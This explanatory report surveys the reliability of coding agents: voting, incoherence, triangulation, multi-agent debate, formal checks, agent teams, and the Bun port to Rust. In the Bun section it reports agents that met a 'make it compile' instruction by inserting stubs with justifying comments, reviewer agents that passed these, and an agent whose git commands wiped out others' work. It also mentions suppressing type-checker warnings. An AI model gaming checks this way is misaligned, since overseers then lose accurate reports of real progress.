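Agents have come closest to matching people at finding functional bugs in open-source code. The best agent finds most of the bugs that human reviewers caught and most of those that were found later. It would probably find more than a reviewer as good as the students, but only a direct comparison that also counted false alarms could confirm this. Agents do worse on large changes and on bugs whose cause is elsewhere in the project.

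Review often takes several rounds, in which the author revises the code and the reviewer checks whether the changes solve the problem. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models and existing review tools on this process. The tools missed most of the defects, and several of the models were also too cautious in reporting them.

Security is harder to assess. According to Shen and colleagues, an earlier study found that a model checking repaired code was right only 55.4 per cent of the time about patches designed to hide a security flaw from it. Ordinary security mistakes may be easier to catch, since both models in Caridad's vendor data found about 70 per cent of the serious ones.

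In the same data, agents appear to struggle to judge whether code fits its purpose. Claude found 40.4 per cent of the bugs that Caridad classed as errors of "semantic intent", and GPT-5.5 found 33.9 per cent, the lowest rate for either model in any category. Human reviewers may have an advantage here if they know the customer or remember why the team made an earlier decision, but none of these studies measured its size.

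Design and maintainability remain largely unmeasured. Yang and colleagues deliberately left the more subjective parts of review to people. Automated reviewers do suggest restructuring code, and one, CodeRabbit, labelled 35 per cent of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions of this kind. But Selvanayagam and Ghaleb relied on CodeRabbit's own labels and didn't check whether the suggestions were good. To find out, somebody would have to follow the code for months and record how much work each later change took.

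Review also teaches the reviewer how the code works. A person who approves the shop's returns function may remember it when the owner changes the returns policy. An instance keeps nothing after its run unless somebody saves its notes, so a shop that uses only agents may have nobody who understands the code in its till.

Keeping a person in the process doesn't guarantee better results. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a model. The developers found more minor issues than without the model's review, but no more serious ones, and they didn't save any time. The comments drew their attention to the places the model had already examined.

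## Methods that make errors less alike or easier to catch

Mixing models reduces coding agents' shared failures only modestly, and hidden tests help only if their expected answers are right. Researchers have also tried to improve the results of repeated runs of one model by voting, comparing the programs or letting the instances discuss their answers. Other checks, such as compilers and proof checkers, don't need a language model.

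### Voting among samples of one model

Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, means asking a model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. Each run reasons from scratch, so an error made in only one run is outvoted. Choi, Zhu and Li tested this in *Debate or Vote* (2025), using five runs on seven sets of questions. Average accuracy rose from 72.0 to 76.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.0 to 72.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, both small models by current standards. The method used about five times as much computation as a single run.

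Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a team can compare their outputs instead. It runs all the programs on the same inputs, groups those that give the same outputs, and keeps one program from the largest group. Unlike the votes in the coding studies, this selection happens once, before release, so the till has to run only one program.

The largest group of agreeing programs can still be wrong. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest problem for which GPT-4o wrote a correct program 7 per cent of the time and made one particular mistake 23 per cent of the time. Drawing more samples would make that mistake more likely to form the largest group.

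### Stopping when one answer leads by k votes

A fixed number of votes wastes samples on easy questions and may be too few for hard ones. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, instead kept sampling answers until one had k more votes than any other. They tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of finishing without an error.

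Each instance made only one move. Its prompt contained the previous move, the positions of the disks and a rule for choosing the next move, and the instance had to return its move and the new positions.

To see how reliable the voting rule is, suppose that each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that there is only one wrong answer. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it must have w + k votes, and any particular sequence of such votes has probability p^(w + k) · (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(w + k) · p^w. The sequence that ends in the right answer is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, which gives:

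P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For p = 0.9 and k = 3, the odds are 9³ to 1, or 729 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9986. This takes 3.7 samples on average. A fixed vote among five samples fails about six times as often.

A failure rate of 1 in 730 would still mean about 1,400 wrong moves in the puzzle. But Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, which got only about one move in a thousand wrong. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the rule picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, or once in a thousand attempts at the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and completed the puzzle without an error. This took at least three samples per move, or more than three million in total. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need few extra samples per move.

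The formula assumes that every move is equally easy. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs of the model never got the same move wrong, which Meyerson and colleagues took as a sign that errors were independent enough. But two independent runs with about ten errors each would share only 0.01 errors on average, so the trial could easily have missed a strong correlation. In the full puzzle, the first two samples were both wrong on more moves than independence predicts. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding, rather than repairing, answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both problems suggest that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

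One move took 18 votes to decide. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published, the model had read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. These answers put the disk on different pegs, which split their votes between two wrong moves. The right answer eventually won, but it would probably have lost if most samples had made the same mistake in the same way. In the shop, the model wrongly writes `days < 30` in eight runs out of ten, so voting until one answer leads by three would select the wrong comparison 98.5 per cent of the time.

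The puzzle suits this method because each move has exactly one right answer, and the answers are short enough for software to check their format and compare them. If each instance had to make many moves at once, two samples would rarely match exactly, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per instance. The prompt also supplied the strategy, and voting would not have revealed a mistake in it because the instances would all have followed it.

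Designing software involves few steps like this. Two good coders may divide the till's program into functions differently, so their designs won't match even if both are sound. Even a small decision can depend on information that no instance has, such as whether the owner wants to accept returns on day 30. Meyerson and colleagues had some success letting agents break up a problem themselves, but the problem was multiplication, which also has a single right answer. They leave open which important tasks people or agents can divide finely enough.

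### Disagreement as a warning

A team can treat disagreement between programs as a sign that something is wrong, instead of choosing one of the programs. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) defines incoherence as the probability that two programs, sampled separately for the same task, give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. Measuring it requires inputs but no expected outputs.

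If each input has only one right output, then at least one of two programs that disagree must be wrong. Both programs have the same probability of being wrong, which Valentin and colleagues call the error, so:

incoherence ≤ 2 × error

The error is therefore at least half the incoherence. In the shop, two sampled functions disagree about a return on day 30 with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If 1 per cent of returns happen on day 30, the incoherence is 0.32 per cent, so the error must be at least 0.16 per cent. The actual error is 0.8 per cent. The incoherence would be the same if two runs in ten were wrong instead of eight, so it doesn't show which program to keep.

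For a yes-or-no function, the probability that two programs disagree on an input with difficulty t is 2t(1 − t). This is highest when half of the possible programs fail on the input, and it falls to zero when they all fail. If every run wrote `days < 30`, there would be no disagreement to warn of the error.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and 1,000 automatically generated inputs. When a model's programs for a task contained an error, incoherence was above zero, meaning at least two programs gave different outputs for the same input, 69 per cent of the time on MBPP and 66 per cent on HumanEval. Generating more programs raised the detection rate. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed errors in 40 per cent of the tasks that had faulty programs, ten in 72 per cent and fifty in 81 per cent. Ten programs for each of the 426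 tasks cost about $9, and fifty cost $44.

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased GPT-4o's detection rate on MBPP from 54 to about 80 per cent. But Almeida and colleagues found that models write fewer working programs at higher temperatures, so some of the extra disagreement may come from extra faults.

Agreement between programs is much weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that something is wrong. On MBPP tasks where Valentin and colleagues observed no disagreement, the programs still gave the wrong output on 19 per cent of inputs on average, compared with 30 per cent for all tasks. In nearly all these cases, the programs gave the same wrong output. Some of these outputs may come from reasonable readings of the task that differ from the official answer. Comparing outputs would also fail to expose the identical wrong programs that Richter and Papadakis found.

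Valentin and colleagues claim that their method never raises a false alarm, but this holds only if each input has only one right output. The voucher sentence allows two readings, so two programs could disagree even though each follows it. That disagreement would still be useful, because the team could ask the owner which reading is right.

### Changing the problem

Sampled programs often share a mistake because they solve the same problem the same way. In semantic triangulation, a method from Dai and colleagues, a model rewrites the task as a related one that probably needs a different algorithm. The model then writes programs for both tasks, and software checks whether the programs are consistent with each other.

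Suppose the original task is to square a whole number, and the inverse task is to list every whole number with a given square. A correct squaring program turns −2 into 4, and a correct inverse program turns 4 into −2 and 2. If the squaring program doubled numbers by mistake, it would turn 3 into 6. Given 6, a correct inverse program would return an empty list. The mistake would go unnoticed only if the inverse program listed the numbers whose double is 6.

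The benefit comes from pairing common mistakes with rare ones. Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability 0.2, makes one common mistake with probability 0.5, and makes each of three rarer mistakes with probability 0.1. Two programs for the same task behave alike with probability 0.2² + 0.5² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.32. Both are correct with probability 0.04, so a program that agrees with another has only a 12.5 per cent chance of being correct.

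Now suppose the inverse task has the same probabilities, but each task's common mistake is consistent with one of the other's rare mistakes. The two programs are then consistent with probability 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.16, and a program that passes the check has a 25 per cent chance of being right.

Dai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how models err, at least one transformation has this effect. The proof doesn't show that inverting a task has that effect, so they tested inversion on 175 LiveCodeBench problems with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, a program that passed the consistency check was 24 per cent more likely to be correct than one that passed the best of the alternative checks, which included agreement with model-written tests.

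The method can also find a correct program that voting would miss. In the contest problem that GPT-4o solved only 7 per cent of the time, the program receives a string with some letters replaced by question marks and has to fill them in so that the letters of a target word appear in order. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o write two kinds of program. One kind listed all the valid ways to fill in a string, and the other took a filled-in string and listed the target words that would allow it. They found a consistent pair, one program of each kind, and used the list of valid strings to identify a correct solution to the original problem.

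Superficial changes to the task, such as translating it into Chinese or shifting a value by one, barely improved on voting. These results suggest that rephrasing the prompt, which Meyerson and colleagues propose as a way to reduce shared errors, may not be enough.

Triangulation used 4.9 times as many tokens as voting and took 2.5 times as long. In about two-thirds of its failures, it gave no answer even though a correct program was available, usually because the model couldn't solve the rewritten task. In the rest, it selected a wrong program. Half of these came from errors shared by both tasks, often because the model had solved the inverse task by calling its own solution to the original. For example, an inverse program might try many numbers and list those that the faulty squaring program turns into 6, which would make the two programs consistent even though both were wrong.

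The method also fails to catch a misread requirement, because both tasks come from the same text. Dai and colleagues assume that descriptions are unambiguous. A model that takes "within 30 days" to exclude day 30 will probably do so both when it decides whether to accept a return and when it lists the purchase dates that qualify. The method is also poorly suited to yes-or-no functions like the shop's, because the inputs that give "yes" may be too many to list.

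### Letting instances discuss their answers

In a debate, several instances answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own. After one or more rounds, they vote. A good argument may persuade the instances that made a mistake, but their errors can also become more alike because they no longer answer independently.

Choi and colleagues compared debates among five instances with votes among five instances that never communicated. The table shows each model's average accuracy on the seven sets of questions. The debate figures are for the most accurate of nine debate set-ups for each model.

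| | One instance | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Qwen did better with voting than with the debate only because of one set of arithmetic questions, on which voting scored 99 per cent and the debate 76 per cent. On the other six sets, the two methods were practically equal. Llama did better with voting even when the arithmetic questions were excluded. None of the tasks involved writing programs.

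Choi and colleagues explain why debate adds so little by treating each instance's belief much like an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. An instance answers by drawing a ball, then adds one ball to its urn for every answer it reads. Suppose five instances each start with ten balls, six of them for the right answer. On average, three of the five answers are right, so each instance then has nine balls out of fifteen for the right answer, which is still 60 per cent. A particular debate may drift towards the right answer or away from it, but the average stays the same.

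This model gives every answer the same weight, however good the argument for it. Debate could do better if correct arguments were more persuasive. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat voting under certain conditions, including that a correct answer is present at the start. Choi and colleagues also tried an artificial rule that kept any instance with the right answer from changing it, which raised Qwen's average accuracy to about 83 per cent, well above voting. A real team doesn't know which answers are right, but coders could get part of this benefit by running tests on each proposal.

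Giving agents different job titles did not make debate consistently better than voting. Five Qwen2.5-7B agents, assigned the roles of mathematician, lawyer, economist, programmer and general assistant, solved 93.7 per cent of school mathematics problems by voting but at most 89.0 per cent by debating. On medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2 per cent by debating and 82.4 per cent by voting.

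*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested debates among ten model instances on hard mathematics problems and found that mixing models could raise or lower scores. Teams of only Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8 per cent, but replacing half of the instances with Llama 3.1 8B lowered this to 33.7 per cent. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral scored 62.0 per cent, far more than teams of either model alone. The Qwen and Llama debate used three times as many tokens as having each instance correct its own answer independently.

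Debate can also hide disagreement. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) warns that debating agents can become unanimous on a wrong answer. According to *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), agents tend to conform to the majority and may give different answers when assured of privacy. Agreement between instances after a debate is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between instances that never communicated.

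*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes starting a debate from differing answers, by sampling more answers than the debate needs and keeping a selection with as many distinct ones as possible. This makes it more likely that at least one is right, but it discards the evidence of how common each answer was. If eight samples out of ten are right and the other two contain different mistakes, a team of three chosen this way would have two wrong members. If all ten samples contain the same mistake, every member of the team will have it.

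### Checks that do not come from a language model

Conventional checking software isn't trained on the same data as the coding agent, so it hasn't learned the same habits, and a convincing explanation can't influence it. But each kind of check can establish only certain properties of a program.

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker checks that the parts of a program exchange the right kinds of data. If the coder passes a receipt number to a function that expects a date, the type checker can report it before anyone runs the program. But both tools accept either `days < 30` or `days <= 30`, because both compare whole numbers, so they miss the error if the coder picks the wrong one. Many type checkers also let programmers switch off a warning with a comment in the code, so a team has to stop agents from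 passing the check that way.

A proof checker examines a proof that a program meets a formal specification and accepts it only if every step follows. A valid proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. An unreliable model can safely write the proof, because the checker will reject a faulty one. The specification itself may still be wrong, as with the voucher list.

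Models often write specifications that are too weak. For the contest problem with question marks, in 73 per cent of its attempts GPT-4o wrote a formal condition that accepted both a correct program and the most common faulty one. Dai and colleagues found that, of the generated conditions for LiveCodeBench that accepted at least one program, 15 per cent failed to distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one.

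Proofs can also be hard to produce. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which models verified only 15 per cent of correct Python solutions to HumanEval problems, so they tested their own consistency conditions on sample inputs instead of proving them. Newer models may do better.

If the shop already has a working till, the team can run last year's returns through both the old program and the new one. If the old program accepted returns on day 30, the comparison exposes the kettle fault even if every agent misread the sentence. But the old program may have faults too, and if the owner has changed the policy, some differences are intentional.

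*SmartOracle* (Srinivasan, Menzies and d'Amorim, 2026) used such comparisons on JavaScript engines, the programs that run the code in web pages. Two days of automatic testing on 50 processor cores produced more than 10,000 differences between engines. Most such differences are harmless because the language standard leaves some behaviour open, such as how engines display the source text of certain functions.

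Somebody has to compare each difference with the standard, and Srinivasan and colleagues gave this job to agents. One agent found the code responsible, another looked up the relevant rule, and a third checked the conclusion by running code. On past cases, the system identified 84 per cent of the real bugs, with a false positive rate of 18 per cent. It also found eight previously unknown bugs. Using agents for this brings back the risk that a model misreads the specification. Also, if all the engines share a bug, there is no difference to investigate.

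Production monitoring records how a program behaves after release, including crashes, slow responses and the number of refused returns. It can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only after they have started to affect users. It also needs some way to recognise a failure. A crash is obvious, but a wrongly refused return looks like any other refusal in the records.

Releasing a program gradually limits the damage from a fault. Suppose a chain of 50 shops handles 2,000 returns a day, and the program wrongly refuses the 1 per cent that are made on day 30. If one wrongly refused customer in ten complains, the first complaint will come, on average, from the tenth customer refused. With the program in every shop, that complaint comes after half a day, and if the fix takes another day, about 20 more customers are refused. With the program in one shop, the complaint takes about 25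 days, but the shop will probably not wrongly refuse anyone else during the fix. Either way, the complaint has to reach someone who knows the owner's policy, because an agent that checks it against the written specification may conclude that the refusal was correct.

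## Whole projects run by teams of agents

Besides handling returns, a till has to record sales, take payments and issue refunds. Several agents can write these parts at the same time, but each part may pass its own tests and still not work with the others.

### What agents need to know about each other's work

Suppose one agent writes the part of a shop's till software that records sales and another writes the part that issues refunds. The first stores the price of a £25 kettle as 2500, in pence. The second expects prices in pounds, so it refunds £2,500. Both agents followed the specification, which didn't give a unit. Their tests pass because each agent made up test records in its own unit.

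A single agent would probably have avoided this, because its decision to use pence would still have been in its context when it wrote the refund code. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call the overhead of dividing work between agents a "coordination tax". Agents in a team have to compress what they have done into messages, which leave things out.

Shared habits make two instances worse at checking each other's work, but can help them work together. If two agents separately choose pence 70 per cent of the time and pounds otherwise, they agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If they run on a model that chooses pence 95 per cent of the time, they agree 90.5 per cent of the time. Larger teams can't rely on habit alone, because ten such agents would all choose the same unit only 60 per cent of the time.

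It is safer to write "prices are in pence" in a document that every agent reads. But a shared document also spreads mistakes. If it says that all refunds go to the customer's card, every agent will build on that rule, and customers who paid in cash won't get their money back.

A team therefore has to choose what its agents share. The tester needs to be told that prices are in pence, or its tests will reject correct code. It doesn't need the coder's explanation of how refunds work. If that explanation is wrong, the tester could write tests that expect the same wrong answers.

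### Teams organised by role

MetaGPT and ChatDev were early systems for running a whole project with agents. Hong and colleagues designed MetaGPT to develop an entire software system automatically, and Qian and colleagues gave ChatDev's agents separate roles in design, coding and testing. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 106 papers on such systems and found that cooperation between roles was the most common of 16 design patterns. The designers' most common reason for their choices was to improve code quality.

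Cemri and colleagues studied why such teams fail. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports that they identified 14 kinds of failure from 1,642 records of agents working in five multi-agent frameworks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the three groups of failures: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work. The clash between pence and pounds is an example of misalignment, and would also be a gap in checking if nobody had tested a sale and its refund together.

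Cai and colleagues report that Cemri and colleagues traced failures to both the design of the teams and the limits of the models. A better model would therefore not prevent all of these failures.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes two such failures in teams of agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one, the agents worked in sequence, and later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, the agents criticised one another's forecasts, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. The first failure could easily happen in software, where a coder may assume that the specifier has asked the owner about every doubtful case.

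Records of failures don't show whether a single agent would have done better. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, classifies communication breakdowns using only conversations that ended in a wrong answer. Some of the same breakdowns may happen in conversations that end in a correct answer.

### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave both the same tools and instructions and matched the total number of steps they could take, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. They tried four kinds of team:

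- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and the system joins their results without comparing them.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task with one another over several rounds.
- **Centralised:** a lead agent divides up the work, checks the results and combines them.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the work, but the others can also communicate directly.

The table shows average success rates on three sets of tasks. The software tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from GitHub projects. The planning tasks involve crafting objects in the game Minecraft.

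| | Software issues | Financial analysis | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Hybrid team | 51.1% | 60.4% | 34.6% |
| Centralised team | 50.6% | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Decentralised team | 49.4% | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Independent team | 44.4% | about 55% | 17.0% |

Teams did much better at financial analysis because the work divided naturally. One agent could read a company's filings while another read the news, and a lead agent could combine their findings. In the planning tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third job was needed.

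On the software issues, no kind of team beat the single agent, but most of the differences are too small to mean much. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested eight models on 20 tasks each, and the hybrid team trailed the single agent by about two attempts in 160. The independent team trailed it by about 12, but this isn't evidence against voting, because that team never compared its members' answers.

#### Whether better agents need less help

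Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. They fitted a regression in which, with everything else held fixed, the effect of more agents on performance is proportional to:

0.040 − 0.236 × P

P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect turns negative when P exceeds 0.17 (0.040/0.236), which the paper converts to a success rate of about 45 per cent.

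The true threshold could be considerably higher or lower, because the first coefficient, 0.040, has a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Results for whole sets of tasks also don't follow the rule exactly. On a set of office tasks, single agents succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time and decentralised teams 66.4 per cent. On a set of command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded only 34.4 per cent of the time, centralised teams did worse, at 27.8 per cent.

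Kim, Gu and colleagues explain the software results by saying that a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement. But their single agents failed on nearly half of the issues, so a good reviewer had plenty to fix. In Xiang and colleagues' study, a second instance of GPT-5.5 fixed many of the faulty programs written by the first, even though the first was well above the supposed threshold. That reviewer had extra computation, though, while Kim, Gu and colleagues' teams had to share a fixed budget.

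The comparison also varied how the agents communicated but not whether they specialised in coding, testing or review, so it is better evidence about dividing up work than about checking it. A team that assigns four agents to one small repair, each with a quarter of the budget, should expect no benefit. These results don't show what would happen if the team gave the whole repair to one agent and added a separate reviewer.

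#### What "error amplification" measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens the agents used, of the extra work caused by failures of coordination. They don't compare numbers of wrong answers, so they are a weaker argument for having a lead agent check the work than they first appear.

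The corresponding figures for wrong answers are much lower. On the software issues, the independent team failed 55.6 per cent of the time and the single agent 47.8 per cent, a ratio of 1.16. The centralised team's ratio was 1.03. The token-based measure had no significant relationship with performance once the regression accounted for other features of the teams.

The experiment showed more clearly that teams use more tokens, needing 1.6 to 6.2 times as many as a single agent for the same performance. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. Newer models may coordinate better, but they can also do more alone.

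### Porting Bun to Rust

Large projects are a better test of whether agents can work as a team, because one agent may not be able to keep all the code in its context. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project in which up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once. Bun is a widely used toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in the programming language Zig, and by 2026 it had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments.

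Sumner wanted to get rid of a recurring kind of memory bug. In Zig, programmers have to write code to release memory once the program has finished with it. If they release it too early, the program may read whatever has replaced the old data, an error called a use-after-free. Releasing the same memory twice can also crash the program. Rust's compiler rejects these mistakes in ordinary code, although programmers can mark parts of a program as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check.

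Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year to rewrite Bun in another language. He did it in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows, each of which assigned tasks to instances of Claude in a loop. This is the developer's own account, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

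#### Who did what

| Role | Who did it | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to translating the code | The Zig program |
| Coding | Up to 64 instances of Claude | The Zig program |
| Testing | Automated runs of the existing tests, with Claude fixing the failures | A test suite with a million assertions |
| Review | Two fresh instances of Claude for each change, with Sumner checking the workflows' output | None |

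Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Claude recorded the results in a guide, and a workflow produced a second document listing how long the program needs each piece of data. Other instances of Claude checked both documents for conflicts, and Sumner read them too. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

For each change, one instance wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and at first none of it worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors by Sumner's count, and a workflow divided these among the 64 instances. The team then ran Bun's tests. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen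 from 972 to 23, and by 14 May 2026 the tests passed on all six platforms Sumner tracked.

Most of the specification therefore existed before the agents started. If Sumner's agents had been unsure what a function should do, they could have looked at the Zig version. The tests were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run on the new program without translation. Their expected answers also didn't depend on how the agents read the Zig code.

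Such a port preserves old mistakes. If the shop ported its till this way, the new program would still contain `days < 30`, and the customer with the kettle would still be refused a refund. Sumner wanted as few changes in behaviour as possible, so for his purposes this would count as success. A team writing a new till would have no old program to copy and no ready-made tests.

#### Agents that got in one another's way

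The first attempt to translate all the files went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared a folder and used Git, a program that records changes to code. One agent ran a command that sets aside unsaved changes, including the other agents' work. A second agent ran the command that brings such changes back, and a third ran one that discards them.

Sumner made four copies of the project and assigned 16 agents to each, because giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk. He also prohibited any Git command that did more than save a specific file. The agents' problem was that they didn't know what the others were doing, not that they had misunderstood the program they were translating.

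Sumner's 64 agents mostly didn't need to talk to each other, because they followed the same written guides and the workflows gave them separate files or errors to work on. Coordinating by talking would have required a lot of discussion, since 64 agents form 2,016 pairs.

This may explain why he could use so many agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams developing applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. In larger teams, coordination used more tokens than dividing the work saved. A team smaller than eight may be cheaper still, because the total number of tokens kept rising as the team grew. These results concern cost, so they don't show which team size produces the most reliable software.

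Another problem looks more like a failure by both coders and reviewers. When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that don't do the real work, and added long comments to justify these workarounds. The reviewers apparently let the changes through until Sumner told them to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He says the problem stopped within a few hours. It was a person who noticed that the agents were following the instruction without achieving its purpose.

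#### What the reviewers caught

One of the bugs Sumner describes shows why the compiler wasn't enough. Bun uses libuv, a C library, to communicate with other programs. When Bun calls libuv to close a connection, libuv closes it a little later and then releases the connection's memory. The agent's Rust code also released that memory, immediately after the call, so libuv would have used memory that had already been released and then released it again.

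The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what libuv will do later. A reviewer noticed the bug, which was the kind Sumner had adopted Rust to prevent, and the fix was to stop Rust from releasing the memory.

Sumner says the reviewers received only the changed code, without the coder's reasoning, because a coder is biased towards getting its work accepted. The evidence that models favour their own code is weak, but withholding the reasoning also prevents a mistaken explanation from persuading the reviewer. Sumner gives three examples of bugs the reviewers caught and says there were many more. He doesn't report how many they missed, so we can't tell from this project what share of bugs reviewers catch when they run on the same model as the coder.

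A person also could not have reviewed all the code in that time. The port added more than a million lines, and reading them at 500 lines an hour would take one person more than 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

#### Defects since the port

The existing tests couldn't rule out new memory bugs. Such bugs had kept getting into the Zig version despite the same test suite, automatic memory checks on every change and constant testing with random programs. If an agent made a similar mistake in unsafe Rust, the tests could miss it too.

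Developers found more problems after the port. They fixed 36 reachable security issues between 11 and 17 May, according to *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) in Changelog, an unofficial record of changes to open-source projects. On 5 June, they fixed several memory problems, including use-after-free bugs, according to *GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails* (2026). Neither entry indicates whether the port introduced these faults or copied them from the Zig version.

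Early users seem to have had few problems. Sumner says that Anthropic's Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code. This confirms that Anthropic was using the port but doesn't show how often it failed.

The company Prisma ran the Rust version in its own service and found that it behaved better than the stable version under the conditions that mattered to Prisma. It also found the new code easier to contribute to, which is rare outside evidence on how maintainable agent-written code is. But Prisma said somebody still needed to audit the unsafe code, review the translation and rework parts of it in pieces small enough for a person to understand.

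The public release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August, and *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) followed on 4 September with fixes for 202 issues. That number can't be used to judge the port, because some of the issues may have come from the Zig version and others from features new in Bun 1.4, such as a built-in tool for controlling a web browser. A fair comparison would trace each fault to its origin and count how many the port added and how many it removed.

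The port shows that agents can carry out most of the coding and review in a large project and produce software that people use. But one engineer set the goal, chose the method and corrected the process whenever it went wrong. The agents also had a working program to imitate and an extensive test suite. The port is therefore much weaker evidence that agents can do all the work when given only an owner's wishes.

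### What merge and revert rates leave out

One project can't show how reliable agents' work is in general, so researchers also track large numbers of changes. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that 802 developers produced 2.09 times as many pull requests with coding agents. The share that was merged stayed flat, as did the share that was later reverted, or removed after merging.

Even if the revert rate stays flat, more changes mean more reverts. If developers revert 2 per cent of merged changes, 100 changes lead to two reverts and 209 lead to about four. Users would see about twice as many of these failures in the same period. Reliability is compared here over the same amount of work, so it would not have fallen, but the extra failures matter to a company that has to deal with the complaints.

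Developers can revert only the faulty changes they notice. Suppose that 4 per cent of changes written by people are faulty, and developers find and revert half of them. Suppose also that 8 per cent of changes written with agents are faulty, and developers find and revert a quarter. Both groups have a revert rate of 2 per cent, but 6 per cent of the changes written with agents remain faulty, compared with 2 per cent of those written by people.

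When developers merge twice as many changes, they could easily notice a smaller share of the faults. They have more changes to search when something breaks and less time to become familiar with each one. Faults in recent changes have also had less time to appear.

Developers can also correct a faulty change by writing another change instead of reverting it, and agents make this easier. A team that starts fixing faults this way will have fewer reverts even if its code is no better. To compare reliability, researchers would need to trace later fixes to the changes that made them necessary, and look for faults nobody has reported.

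The flat merge rate has a similar weakness. If reviewers have the same hours but twice as many pull requests, they can spend only about half as long on each. They may approve the same share because the changes are just as good, or because they read them less carefully.

#### Whether maintainers accept the code

Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, may reject code that passes every test, for instance because it would be hard to maintain. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* mentions two 2026 studies, by Ehsani and colleagues and by Alam and colleagues, that measure success by whether real projects accept the code. This measure can capture problems that tests miss.

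Acceptance is a poor measure of reliability. Maintainers may reject a correct change because they don't want the feature or somebody else has already done the work. They also accept faulty changes, including those that introduced half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' collection.

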